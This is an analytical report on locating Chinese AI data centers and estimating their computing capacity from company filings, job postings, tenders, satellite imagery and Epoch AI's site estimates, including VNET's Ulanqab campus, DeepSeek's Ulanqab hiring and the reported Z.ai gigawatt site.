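VNET also gives separate utilization rates for "mature" data centers, which are at least 80% used, and "ramp-up" ones, which are below that level. The rates were 92.5% and 36.6%. Since 744 MW of the 1,007 MW total was in use, these rates imply that about 672 MW of capacity was in mature data centers and 335 MW, or a third of VNET's wholesale capacity, was in ramp-up ones. A satellite photograph could show all the ramp-up data centers as complete, with cooling installed, even though most of their combined capacity was unused.

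Even a careful company can make errors in its disclosures. In the summary at the top of the release, the company wrote that used capacity rose "to 45.5%" over the year, which looks like a utilization rate. It should be "by 45.5%", since used capacity rose from 511 MW to 744 MW.

VNET's results identify sites only by code. The company credits most of the second quarter's growth in used capacity to "N-HB Campus 03" and "N-OR Campus 01", and most of the first quarter's to N-HB Campus 03 and "N-OR Campus 02A". HB is a common abbreviation for Hebei province, but OR is harder to interpret. One of the N-OR campuses could well be in Ulanqab, where VNET has been building heavily, but the results don't link the code to a city. Some companies' codes are easier to read. GDS has used HL1 for Huailai 1 and LF10 for Langfang 10, both named after places near Beijing.

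Press releases about single orders can reveal a data center's location without identifying the customer. Reuters' *VNET Group Secures 40MW Order for New IDC Campus* (2025) names the Gu'an campus, south of Beijing, and mentions support for Chinese chips, but describes the customer only as "a leading internet company". VNET's second-quarter results likewise attribute a 345 MW order to "a leading cloud service provider". Quartr's *VNET Group (VNET) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) adds that the top 20 customers bring in 59.4% of revenue, but none of these sources shows which campuses those customers use.

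### Why chip owners reveal less

ByteDance is private, so it doesn't report to public shareholders. Huawei is owned by its employees and publishes an annual report, but the report also covers its phone and telecom equipment businesses. Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong, but its accounts combine all its data centers with the rest of its business, and no single campus is large enough to matter much to its investors. A single campus matters more to VNET's investors because it can make up a fifth of the company's rentable capacity.

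These companies also have reasons not to publish a list of their sites and chips. It would help competitors and could draw the attention of American officials who enforce export controls.

Companies tend to volunteer information that flatters them. According to Caixin Global's digest, Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of Ulanqab's data centers and runs them on 90% green power. If "nearly half" refers to capacity, that would be around 500 MW, several times Epoch AI's figure for Alibaba's Zhangbei campus. But it may be a count of buildings, many of which could hold ordinary cloud servers.

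Government documents sometimes give more detail about these companies' sites than the companies do. An official list of green data centers for 2023 names Building A of Alibaba's data center in Qianqi, a district of Ulanqab. It also includes Building 5 at a site named after Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok. Liquid cooling there allows more than 21 kW per cabinet, almost enough for two AI servers like the one in the Nanning tender, so the building could hold AI chips.

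Researchers can also find data centers through local subsidiaries. Baxtel, a data center directory, lists a computing center in Datong whose developer is Volcengine (Datong) Technology, named after ByteDance's cloud business. ByteDance also needs permission to build, even when it doesn't tell investors about a building. In Horinger, a local planning committee had to approve the design of another ByteDance center, and China Daily's account of the approval lists four data center buildings and a 110 kV substation.

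### Who is inside VNET's Ulanqab campus?

If ByteDance uses the Bayin campus, it would be VNET's tenant and wouldn't need those permits in its own name. VNET has described the campus as built for large language models and work related to training them, but it doesn't name a tenant. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as the "speculative" chip owner and user but doesn't explain why. For Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, it lists Alibaba as the owner without qualification and as the "likely" user.

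The best public evidence linking ByteDance to VNET is a March 2026 report by Bloomberg journalists Cao and Cai. People familiar with the matter told them that ByteDance had ordered about 500 MW from VNET's data centers in China. Cao and Cai did not name a site, and neither company commented.

VNET's own figures support Bloomberg's report. VNET mentioned 517 MW of orders on a call with investors, transcribed in StatementDog's *VNET Group, Inc. (VNET) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, and had disclosed them with the previous quarter's results. The total is close to Bloomberg's figure, though it could include orders from several customers.

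The figures also suggest that the order was for the Bayin campus. At the end of March, only 38 MW of the wholesale capacity in service had no customer, so most of a new 500 MW order had to be for buildings that weren't ready. Insider Monkey's *VNET Group, Inc. (NASDAQ:VNET) Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* gives 516 MW under construction then, with customers already committed to 85.8% of it, or about 443 MW. Epoch AI expects the Bayin campus to grow by 479 MW by late 2027. If that is roughly right and most of it was already under construction in March, the campus made up most of what VNET was building, and VNET would have had little room elsewhere for a 500 MW customer.

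This makes ByteDance a good guess for the unfinished buildings at Bayin. It is much weaker evidence for the four that Epoch AI lists as operating, since all of them were structurally complete by September 2025, months before the reported order. Someone else may have rented those, or ByteDance may have rented them under an earlier contract.

Tencent fits the older buildings about as well as ByteDance does. It is a VNET customer, according to Cao and Cai. Huxiu's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the city's big data bureau lists Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek as companies with model-training projects in Ulanqab. The list confirms that ByteDance is active in the city, but it doesn't connect any of the four to VNET. ByteDance's link to the part of the campus now running therefore seems best labeled "speculative".

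VNET's results raise a separate doubt about how full those four buildings were. Epoch AI estimates that the campus grew from 38 MW in July 2025 to 221 MW on 1 December. But customers' use of wholesale capacity across all VNET's sites rose by only 112 MW in the second half of 2025. Unless customers left other sites, they could have been using at most about 150 MW at Bayin at the end of December. The campus would then have had no more than about 84,000 H100e of chips, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 123,000. By June 2026 total use had risen by another 121 MW, which would be enough to fill the four buildings only if Bayin accounted for more than half of the increase.

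A document that names both ByteDance and the campus would settle the tenant's identity. It could be a lease described in a prospectus, a court judgment in a contract dispute, or a contractor's award notice for installing ByteDance's servers at VNET's address. A statement from ByteDance or VNET would also settle it. Another news story citing unnamed sources would add little unless it named the site.

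Even if ByteDance were confirmed as the user, it might not own the chips. VNET's customers normally bring their own servers, but a customer could lease those servers from a company like HEC.

### What 1,604 job postings show

Companies that won't discuss their computing with investors may still have to describe it to job applicants. An analyst copies all the postings on a company's careers site on one day, including the title, city and full text. The analyst then searches the text for the names of chips, the software that runs on them, and phrases such as "self-built data center". Keeping a dated copy matters because companies delete postings once they fill the job.

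Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* is the largest published study of this kind for China. It covers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba, using a snapshot from 23 June 2026.

The job postings mention both Nvidia and Chinese chips. One ByteDance job involves speeding up the software that runs its language models, using CUDA and TensorRT-LLM, two software tools for Nvidia chips. For another job, ByteDance prefers applicants who know chips from Huawei's Ascend line or from Cambricon, another Chinese designer. Z.ai tells applicants that it trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips. That model has 16 billion parameters, and Epoch AI thinks Z.ai's largest models are probably 10 to 100 times bigger.

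Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese companies often use domestic chips to run models but rarely use them for the first and most expensive stage of training large models. Job postings support the first claim fairly well, but they contain no quantities, so they can't show what share of the work runs on each chip.

The postings also show startups renting computing while building their own. Moonshot advertised one job buying cloud computing, another procuring data centers, and a third that involved coordinating the two. MiniMax offered recruits the chance to help build its own data centers. Analysts mapping data centers therefore have to consider that a startup's chips may be spread across several landlords' buildings. Epoch AI found nothing in the postings about computing rented abroad.

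The study is far less helpful on location. Of the postings that gave a place, 93% named Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, and 63% named Beijing. The researchers, programmers and sales staff have their offices in these cities, but their work runs on servers that may be hundreds of kilometers away. A map of the postings would show almost nothing in Inner Mongolia. The remaining 7% are more useful for finding data centers, although they include jobs at foreign offices, such as MiniMax's 16 postings in San Francisco.

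A data center needs few permanent staff, so a few technical job postings in an unexpected city can be better evidence of one than many postings in Beijing.

### DeepSeek advertises in Ulanqab

Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) counted 17 new openings at DeepSeek in March 2026, many of them for work on AI agents. In April, according to Huxiu, DeepSeek advertised two jobs for a data center in Ulanqab, a senior delivery manager and a senior operations engineer, each paying 10,000 to 30,000 yuan a month. It had previously advertised jobs only in Hangzhou and Beijing.

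DeepSeek's job posting for Ulanqab surprised even people who followed the company closely. Before writing *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?* (2026), Xu had assumed that its data centers were mainly in Hangzhou or Beijing.

From the posting alone, readers could conclude only that DeepSeek had, or would soon have, equipment in Ulanqab that it wanted its own staff to install and maintain. The posting didn't show whether DeepSeek would own the building or rent space, and it didn't give the site's size, chips or address. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) reported that the company was planning to build a data center there. This was a reasonable guess, but a company renting space also needs people to manage deliveries and keep servers running.

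More evidence of building came over the summer. In June, Liang's *DeepSeek hiring points to AI infrastructure ambitions beyond rented compute* reported openings for engineers to design and plan data centers, whom a company that rents its data centers would need less. ifeng's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from the end of July that DeepSeek planned to add about 1 GW in Ulanqab. DeepSeek would build part of the capacity and lease the rest, and wanted at least some of it running by late 2027 or early 2028. Z.ai reportedly had a project of the same size.

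ifeng also describes a DeepSeek posting that mentions a gigawatt-scale campus. This is important because the words are DeepSeek's own, while Bloomberg's sources were anonymous. But the job could be in Hangzhou, Beijing or Inner Mongolia, so the posting establishes the ambition without tying it to Ulanqab. The August listings that TechNode describes are broader still, covering everything from megawatt-scale rooms to gigawatt-scale campuses. Yicai's *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure* lists the specialists DeepSeek wanted, including civil engineers, who would be more useful to a company that is putting up buildings.

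So the April posting pointed to the right city more than three months before Bloomberg reported the gigawatt plan. It may also have pointed to computing infrastructure that DeepSeek was already using there. Huxiu argues that DeepSeek was probably using other companies' server rooms in Ulanqab before it decided to build, and Caixin Global's digest includes DeepSeek among the companies with computing infrastructure in the city.

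The Ulanqab government cited the job posting on its website in May, so that page is not independent confirmation of the posting. The big data bureau's list may be independent, but the bureau could also have added DeepSeek after reading the posting.

The 1 GW figure is a plan for the whole project, and DeepSeek's reported chip order would use only part of that capacity. Epoch AI's projection for Building 6 at Horinger implies that each Ascend 950DT needs about 1.8 kW of IT power. At that rate, the 160,000 chips in the September report would need a little under 300 MW, though DeepSeek may order more later. Data Center Map's directory entry, *DeepSeek Ulanqab*, lists the site as "planned" and gives no exact location.

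### Targets, copied advertisements and silence

Companies publicize targets much more than delays. MarketBeat's *VNET Group Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* gives 2036 as the target date for VNET's 10 GW project, which is about ten times the company's wholesale capacity in service today. Even the "total capacity" of over 4 GW in VNET's second-quarter results is mostly planned. The first-quarter total of 2.48 GW consisted of 907 MW in service, 516 MW under construction and 1,056 MW, mostly in Ulanqab, held for future development. The second-quarter total also includes land overseas.

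Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that Envision's campus began operating on 6 August and has a planned capacity of 2 GW. That is about 17 times the 118 MW that Epoch AI lists as running. Epoch AI notes an unconfirmed report that Huawei's Horinger campus could grow to 50 buildings, but leaves this expansion out of its projection.

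The company that advertises a data center job may not be the one whose chips are in the building. At a site rented from VNET, VNET's staff or a contractor's may run the power and cooling, and a contractor may list the job under its own name and in the city of its head office. An analyst looking for ByteDance postings at the Bayin campus could find none even if ByteDance had rented every hall.

Job boards also copy one another. Amazon's *Data Center Technical Support Engineering Operations Engineer, DCEO* has a job number and names the Beijing subsidiary that is hiring. A posting with almost the same title on another website, *Data Center Technical Support Engineering Operations Engineer*, gives Langfang as the location but no employer or date. It could be a copy of an Amazon advertisement, perhaps for a job filled long ago. Counting it as a separate vacancy could lead a researcher to map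 a data center that doesn't exist. The version on the employer's own site is the one to use, though even there a posting may stay up for a year only because nobody has deleted it.

A lack of data center job postings doesn't show that a company isn't building data centers. Epoch AI warns against this kind of inference in its study, because a company may already have a team for the work. Checking postings on only one day can also mislead. An analyst who read DeepSeek's page in March would have formed quite a different view of Ulanqab from one who read it in April.

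## Combining the sources and measuring what they miss

A researcher with an announcement, a tender and a satellite image for the same data center knows more than someone with only one of them, but the advantage is smaller if all three could be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose a site has a 50% chance of being in operation, and each piece of evidence is four times as likely to turn up if the site is operating as if it isn't. One piece raises the chance to 80%, and three independent pieces raise it to 98%. Three articles that repeat one press release leave it at 80%, because if the press release is wrong, all three articles are wrong too.

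Tenders, substations and images combine well because their errors have different causes. A tender may list chips the buyer never gets, a substation may also serve neighboring sites, and an image may show a finished building that is empty. A chip shortage could therefore make the tender misleading without making the substation look any larger.

The investment filing, the energy review and the environmental assessment all start from the developer's own plan. If all three imply 200 MW, the figure probably comes from that plan rather than from three independent estimates. A satellite image doesn't depend on the plan, which is why the Federation of American Scientists recommends images as a check on permits and company publications.

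Statistics can also share a source. Tao cites Epoch AI for the estimate that China has roughly 15% of the world's AI computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) also gives 15%, but it uses a dataset that Epoch AI maintains, so the two figures are probably one estimate. That estimate also covers only the supercomputers the researchers had found, which were a small part of the total. Epoch AI has since used customs records to estimate where chips went, and its *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share since 2022 at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself.

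### Which source answers which question

The table rates what each kind of source usually shows about a single Chinese site. "Silent" means the source normally gives no evidence either way, and "size" means power.

| Source | Exists? | Where? | AI chips? | Running? | Size? | Chip owner and user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local announcements | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Land grants, permits, completion filings | Strong | Strong | Silent | Weak | Weak | Weak |
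| Tenders and award notices | Weak | Weak | Strong | Silent | Weak | Weak |
| Electricity and environmental records | Weak | Weak | Silent | Weak | Weak | Silent |
| Satellite photographs of construction | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Silent |
| Heat, moving fans, vapor, snow | Strong | Silent | Silent | Strong | Weak | Silent |
| Counts of cooling units | Strong | Silent | Weak | Silent | Strong | Silent |
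| Company reports | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Job postings | Weak | Weak | Weak | Silent | Weak | Weak |

An individual document can be stronger evidence than the rating in its row. For example, a published lease that named the tenant would be strong evidence of who uses the data center, but such leases are rare. Tenders are rated "strong" as evidence of the chips the buyer wanted, not of the chips that arrived.

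A permit and a few sharp images can fill in most of the first five columns, but not the chips. No source is strong on the last column, and more images of the same roof won't help. This is why Epoch AI can estimate the power of VNET's Ulanqab campus to within a factor of about 1.4 but still labels the tenant "speculative".

### A gigawatt from one source

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Z.ai, the AI developer formerly called Zhipu, had finished a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips and had started operating part of it. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* reports that Bloomberg's source was one person familiar with the matter. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* adds that this person didn't disclose the location.

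At least ten articles repeated the report, and some changed it. The fullest retelling, 凤凰网's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), says Z.ai is building or operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, but doesn't name a chip maker or place those clusters at the new site. 中财网's *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026) changed this to at least 10,000 chips already installed at the new site. Noqta (2026) placed all the clusters there and stated as fact that they use Huawei's Ascend chips. It also cited "sources close to the company", where Bloomberg had cited one person.

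Tracing each claim to where it first appeared keeps an analyst from wrongly concluding from these articles that several outlets had confirmed the site and that one had identified its chips. This is easy with 东方财富网's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), which credits 凤凰网 for the text, and harder with articles that paraphrase. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) covers the stock market's reaction, but a rising share price shows only that investors believed the report.

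### Can Bloomberg and Epoch AI both be right?

Bloomberg's report seems to conflict with the search that Cottier and Bye described four months later. They found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's Horinger campus, which has 170 MW running. A 1 GW site would have about six times as much power as Horinger.

The most likely explanation is that 1 GW is the site's planned capacity and that most of the site has no chips yet. At about 1.5 kW of IT power per chip, which Epoch AI expects for the next building at Horinger, 1 GW would require about 670,000 Ascend 910Cs. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 to all customers by the end of March 2026. Even if the 1 GW includes cooling and other overheads, the site would need more than half of those 907,000 chips. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but Tom's Hardware notes that advanced chip production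 is already near capacity and that high-bandwidth memory is scarce. It concludes that China can build a 1 GW shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

Cost is another reason to think Z.ai had outside help. Epoch AI assumes that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the buildings, land and utilities. Z.ai had recently raised billions of dollars from share sales and was heading for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. Construction may well be cheaper in China than Epoch AI assumes, but Z.ai could hardly have afforded to fill such a site without a landlord, a lender or a company that leases it chips.

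The operating part could be quite small. Five clusters of 10,000 910Cs would amount to 38,000 H100e and about 75 MW, less than half of Horinger on either measure. Z.ai would need ten or eleven such clusters to match it. If so, Bloomberg and Epoch AI are both right but are measuring different things.

A second possibility is that the gigawatt is spread over several places. Epoch AI would normally count buildings more than about 10 km apart as separate data centers, and each could be smaller than Horinger. The retellings describe a single data center, though, so this fits the report less well.

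Epoch AI could also have missed the site, especially if it lies outside the major hubs that Cottier and Bye searched. They may instead have seen the buildings and attributed them to a landlord, in which case Z.ai could be the unidentified tenant of a campus they had already mapped. Bloomberg's source may also have been wrong, or may have used "completed" to describe a first phase.

To decide between these explanations, researchers first need the location. One sharp image would then do most of the work:

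- Cooling for 100 MW or so, beside halls without equipment, would confirm that 1 GW is the design size.
- Cooling for about 1 GW, with fans turning on most roofs, would mean that Epoch AI had missed the largest AI data center in China.
- A campus that Epoch AI already lists would point to a tenant nobody had identified, and a lease or an award notice naming Z.ai could confirm it.

Two other checks don't require the site's address. Z.ai's shares trade in Hong Kong, so its 2026 accounts should show heavy construction spending or large lease commitments. A site that drew 700 MW would also stand out in local electricity statistics, since all of Ulanqab's internet data services together drew an average of 920 MW in the first half of 2026.

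### How to measure coverage

The Z.ai case raises the question of how much else the search has missed. Nobody can count undiscovered sites directly, but researchers can estimate how many AI chips exist and compare this with the chips they have placed on a map:

Coverage = capacity at located sites ÷ capacity of all deployed AI chips

Epoch AI estimates its coverage by dividing the sum of its site estimates by its estimate of chip sales, converted into H100 equivalents (H100e). An estimate for one country also needs customs records and domestic production data, because a chip sold to a Chinese company may end up in Malaysia.

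When Epoch AI launched its data center hub, the 13 American sites in it had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered worldwide, or around 15%. Coverage had reached 44% across 86 sites by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Its database now has 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power.

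The wide interval reflects that both the numerator and the denominator are estimates. If all the uncertainty were in the number of chips, the world total could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.5 times the central estimate.

Coverage can also change without anyone finding or losing a site. The revisions to Horinger and Wuhu on 6 November removed 52,000 H100e from the map, almost as much as Wuhu has now. This was mainly because Epoch AI changed its assumptions about the chips.

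### About a tenth of China

In September, only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database were in China, according to Globaia. The database now covers at least five there: Horinger, VNET's campus in Ulanqab, Alibaba's in Zhangbei, Huawei's in Wuhu and Envision's in Ulanqab. Together they have about 875 MW, or 6% of the power in the database.

Epoch AI doesn't give a separate coverage figure for China, but its site estimates allow a rough one. Horinger has 81,000 H100e, VNET's campus 123,000, Zhangbei 32,000 and Wuhu 53,000, for a total of 289,000. Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling implies that China had roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, so these sites account for about 14% of the country's total.

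That share is too high because the site figures are from autumn 2026, while the national total is from almost a year earlier. At the end of 2025, Horinger had only 19,000 H100e, since two of its three running buildings opened later, and Zhangbei had 16,000. Adding VNET's 123,000 gives 158,000 without Wuhu, or at most 211,000 if all of Wuhu's present capacity was already running. That is 8–11% of the national total of 2 million.

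Other national totals allow a check. The table converts the official and IDC figures assuming they are in FP16 without sparsity. IDC is a market research company, and its figure is a projection that Tao cites. The last row is based on Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data, in which the 86 sites had 13.9 million H100e on 1 September. If those sites held 44% of the world's total, the world would have had about 32 million, and the row shows a tenth of that as China's share.

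| National total | Date | Total, H100e | At located sites | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by Epoch AI's smuggling study | End of 2025 | 2.0 million | 158,000–211,000 | 8–11% |
| IDC projection | End of 2025 | 1.0 million | 158,000–211,000 | 15–20% |
| Official | End of 2025 | 1.6 million | 158,000–211,000 | 10–13% |
| Official | September 2026 | 2.6 million | 289,000 | 11% |
| A tenth of Epoch AI's world total | September 2026 | 3.2 million | 289,000 | 9% |

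The IDC row is the least reliable, because official figures had passed its end-of-2025 projection by September 2025. The first and last rows both depend on Epoch AI's chip estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The official totals come from a separate source and still give about 10–13%.

Researchers have therefore measured roughly a tenth of China's AI computing site by site, compared with almost half of the world's. Envision's campus is missing from the table because its first part began operating only in November. Its 118 MW would add about 20,000 H100e if it uses H20s, or almost 60,000 if it uses the same mix of Huawei chips as Horinger. Neither amount would raise the measured share of China's computing much.

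Coverage by number of sites is far lower. Hanso cites official 2023 counts of 60 intelligent computing centers and 633 large or very large data centers of all kinds. By mid-2024 the number of AI data centers, including unfinished ones, had passed 250. Strider and SCSP's list of 207 sites comes much closer to that number, but most of its entries give only a name and an announced capacity, which nobody has checked against an image.

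### Where the other nine tenths could be

Part of the gap comes from Epoch AI's threshold for inclusion. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives it as roughly 100 MW of IT power when a site is complete, and lower outside the United States. Most Chinese sites are probably much smaller. Strider and SCSP's 106 operational sites average about 3,300 petaflops, even with planned phases included. If that figure is for FP16, the average site would need only around 7 MW at Horinger's ratio of power to performance.

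Epoch AI also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. Pilz and colleagues cite an IDC estimate that China had 417 EFLOPS of FP16 computing capacity at the end of 2023, or the equivalent of about 420,000 H100s. That is about a fifth of the 2 million at the end of 2025, and much of it is presumably still in older buildings outside Epoch AI's scope.

Converted buildings are easy to miss, although analysts can sometimes recognize an upgrade from changes outside, as at Alibaba's Zhangbei campus. The first entry for the campus in Globaia's copy of the data records a new arrangement of chillers being installed at three buildings in July 2024. A few floors of chips inside an ordinary office or telecom building would leave much less to see.

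Military sites can be harder to identify because secret projects are exempt from much of the usual paperwork. A satellite can still photograph the building, but an analyst may have no document that explains what it is for. If the official totals also leave out these sites, the coverage figure won't reflect them, because their chips are missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

Smuggled chips may be the largest hidden group. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. Even the low end roughly equals the combined capacity of Horinger, Zhangbei, Wuhu and VNET's campus.

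Epoch AI's estimate is far above some earlier ones, including the figure of around 25,000 restricted chips that two Biden administration officials gave Bloomberg. Part of the difference is due to units, since one Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. The officials may also have counted only chips that investigators had seen, whereas Epoch AI tried to estimate those they had not. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024 alone.

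Trade records give some support for large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of the gap may only reflect differences in how the two customs services record goods. At the price in the Xiaogan filing, the full $3.2 billion gap would buy about 9,000 servers with about 70,000 H200s. That is about a ninth of the median estimate, and the rest would have to come through other routes.

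The estimate of China's coverage also depends on how many chips were smuggled. China would have had about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025 at the low end of the smuggling range, and about 2.9 million at the high end. Coverage on that date would then be between 5% and 13%.

Nobody has shown which buildings the smuggled chips are in. Some could be in sites already mapped, because Epoch AI infers chip types there without explicitly modeling smuggling. If so, those sites have more computing performance than Epoch AI lists.

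### A dataset with the Chinese details removed

Pilz and colleagues found that lowering the size threshold doesn't solve the problem by itself. They counted any system with at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time, which in March 2025 meant about 2,000 H100e, or only a few megawatts. Automated searches found more than 20,000 web pages and about 2,500 possible systems, and two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong.

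Pilz and colleagues then compared the Chinese systems they had found with IDC's national totals. The systems accounted for 14% of the total in 2020, 12% in 2021, 13% in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because IDC's totals include computing outside the researchers' definition. These shares are close to the rough tenth calculated above, although Pilz and colleagues relied mainly on published reports and Epoch AI's site estimates rely mainly on images.

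The companies that matter most for advanced AI are among the worst covered. The dataset includes 8,000 of the roughly 310,000 advanced Nvidia chips that press reports attribute to ByteDance, and none of the 230,000 they attribute to Tencent. It also includes only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. Coverage is better than these numbers suggest, because Chinese sources often give a system's performance without identifying its chips. Pilz and colleagues found a system that might plausibly have done the work for about two thirds of the largest Chinese training runs they checked.

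Pilz and colleagues had the usual trouble with missing number formats, regional totals and rack counts. Readers can't check how they dealt with it, because they withhold their method for finding Chinese systems and leave out identifying details throughout the paper. Their list of sources omits even the Chinese compilations they used. They call this a precaution, and cite a 2023 article by Wei as evidence that Chinese websites named in public reports have later been redacted or replaced with malware. Readers can request the method from Pilz.

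### Does publishing make sources close?

Pilz and colleagues base their precaution on the argument that publishing a finding can destroy the evidence behind it. An official or company may take down a web page that appears in a foreign study, leaving the next researcher with less evidence. The malware is a more serious version of this problem because it puts anyone who follows the citation at risk.

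Chinese organizations have had reasons to reveal less. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, American sanctions often followed announcements of Chinese supercomputers. Those sanctioned included the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centers. In 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Export controls on AI chips began the same year and gave owners of restricted chips another reason to withhold information. But these organizations were reacting to sanctions, so the history doesn't show that a study would make them reveal less if no penalty followed.

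It is harder to establish how far official websites and company registries have closed to foreign users. Some tender sites don't load outside China, and Kondi also found that China restricts the information available. Pilz and colleagues show that closures happen, but they don't say how many sites or registries have closed.

Their own data suggest that greater secrecy had a limited effect, at least until 2024. The number of Chinese systems they added fell in 2021 and 2022 but had risen again by 2024, and coverage never dropped below 10%. One likely reason is that many Chinese organizations still need publicity. City officials want credit for computing centers, public buyers have to attract bids, and listed companies have to tell investors what they are building. But access could still have worsened if researchers were working harder to find the same share.

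Researchers can guard against losing access to sources by saving a dated copy of every document when they first read it. They can also rely more on evidence that Chinese authorities don't control, such as commercial satellite images, VNET's filings in New York and the customs records of China's trading partners. This evidence is good for finding buildings and estimating totals, but it would not replace tenders well, because they are the only strong public evidence of the chips inside.

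Withholding names also prevents other people from finding mistakes. Epoch AI names the largest Chinese sites it tracks, publishes marked images of them and describes the evidence for each date, so outsiders can see that its estimate for Zhangbei fell to a quarter of its earlier value, and why. They couldn't spot a similar error in the Chinese entries whose names and sources Pilz and colleagues removed.

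How much to publish probably depends on the source. Naming a large campus does little harm because the campus will still be there after Epoch AI publishes, but a small local website is much easier to take down. For example, Epoch AI quotes a local government announcement about the completion filing for Building 2 at Horinger. If local governments stopped posting such announcements, researchers could still photograph the buildings but would lose one of the few official dates they have. Publishing the estimate but sharing the document only with researchers who ask would protect such a source and still let somebody check the work.
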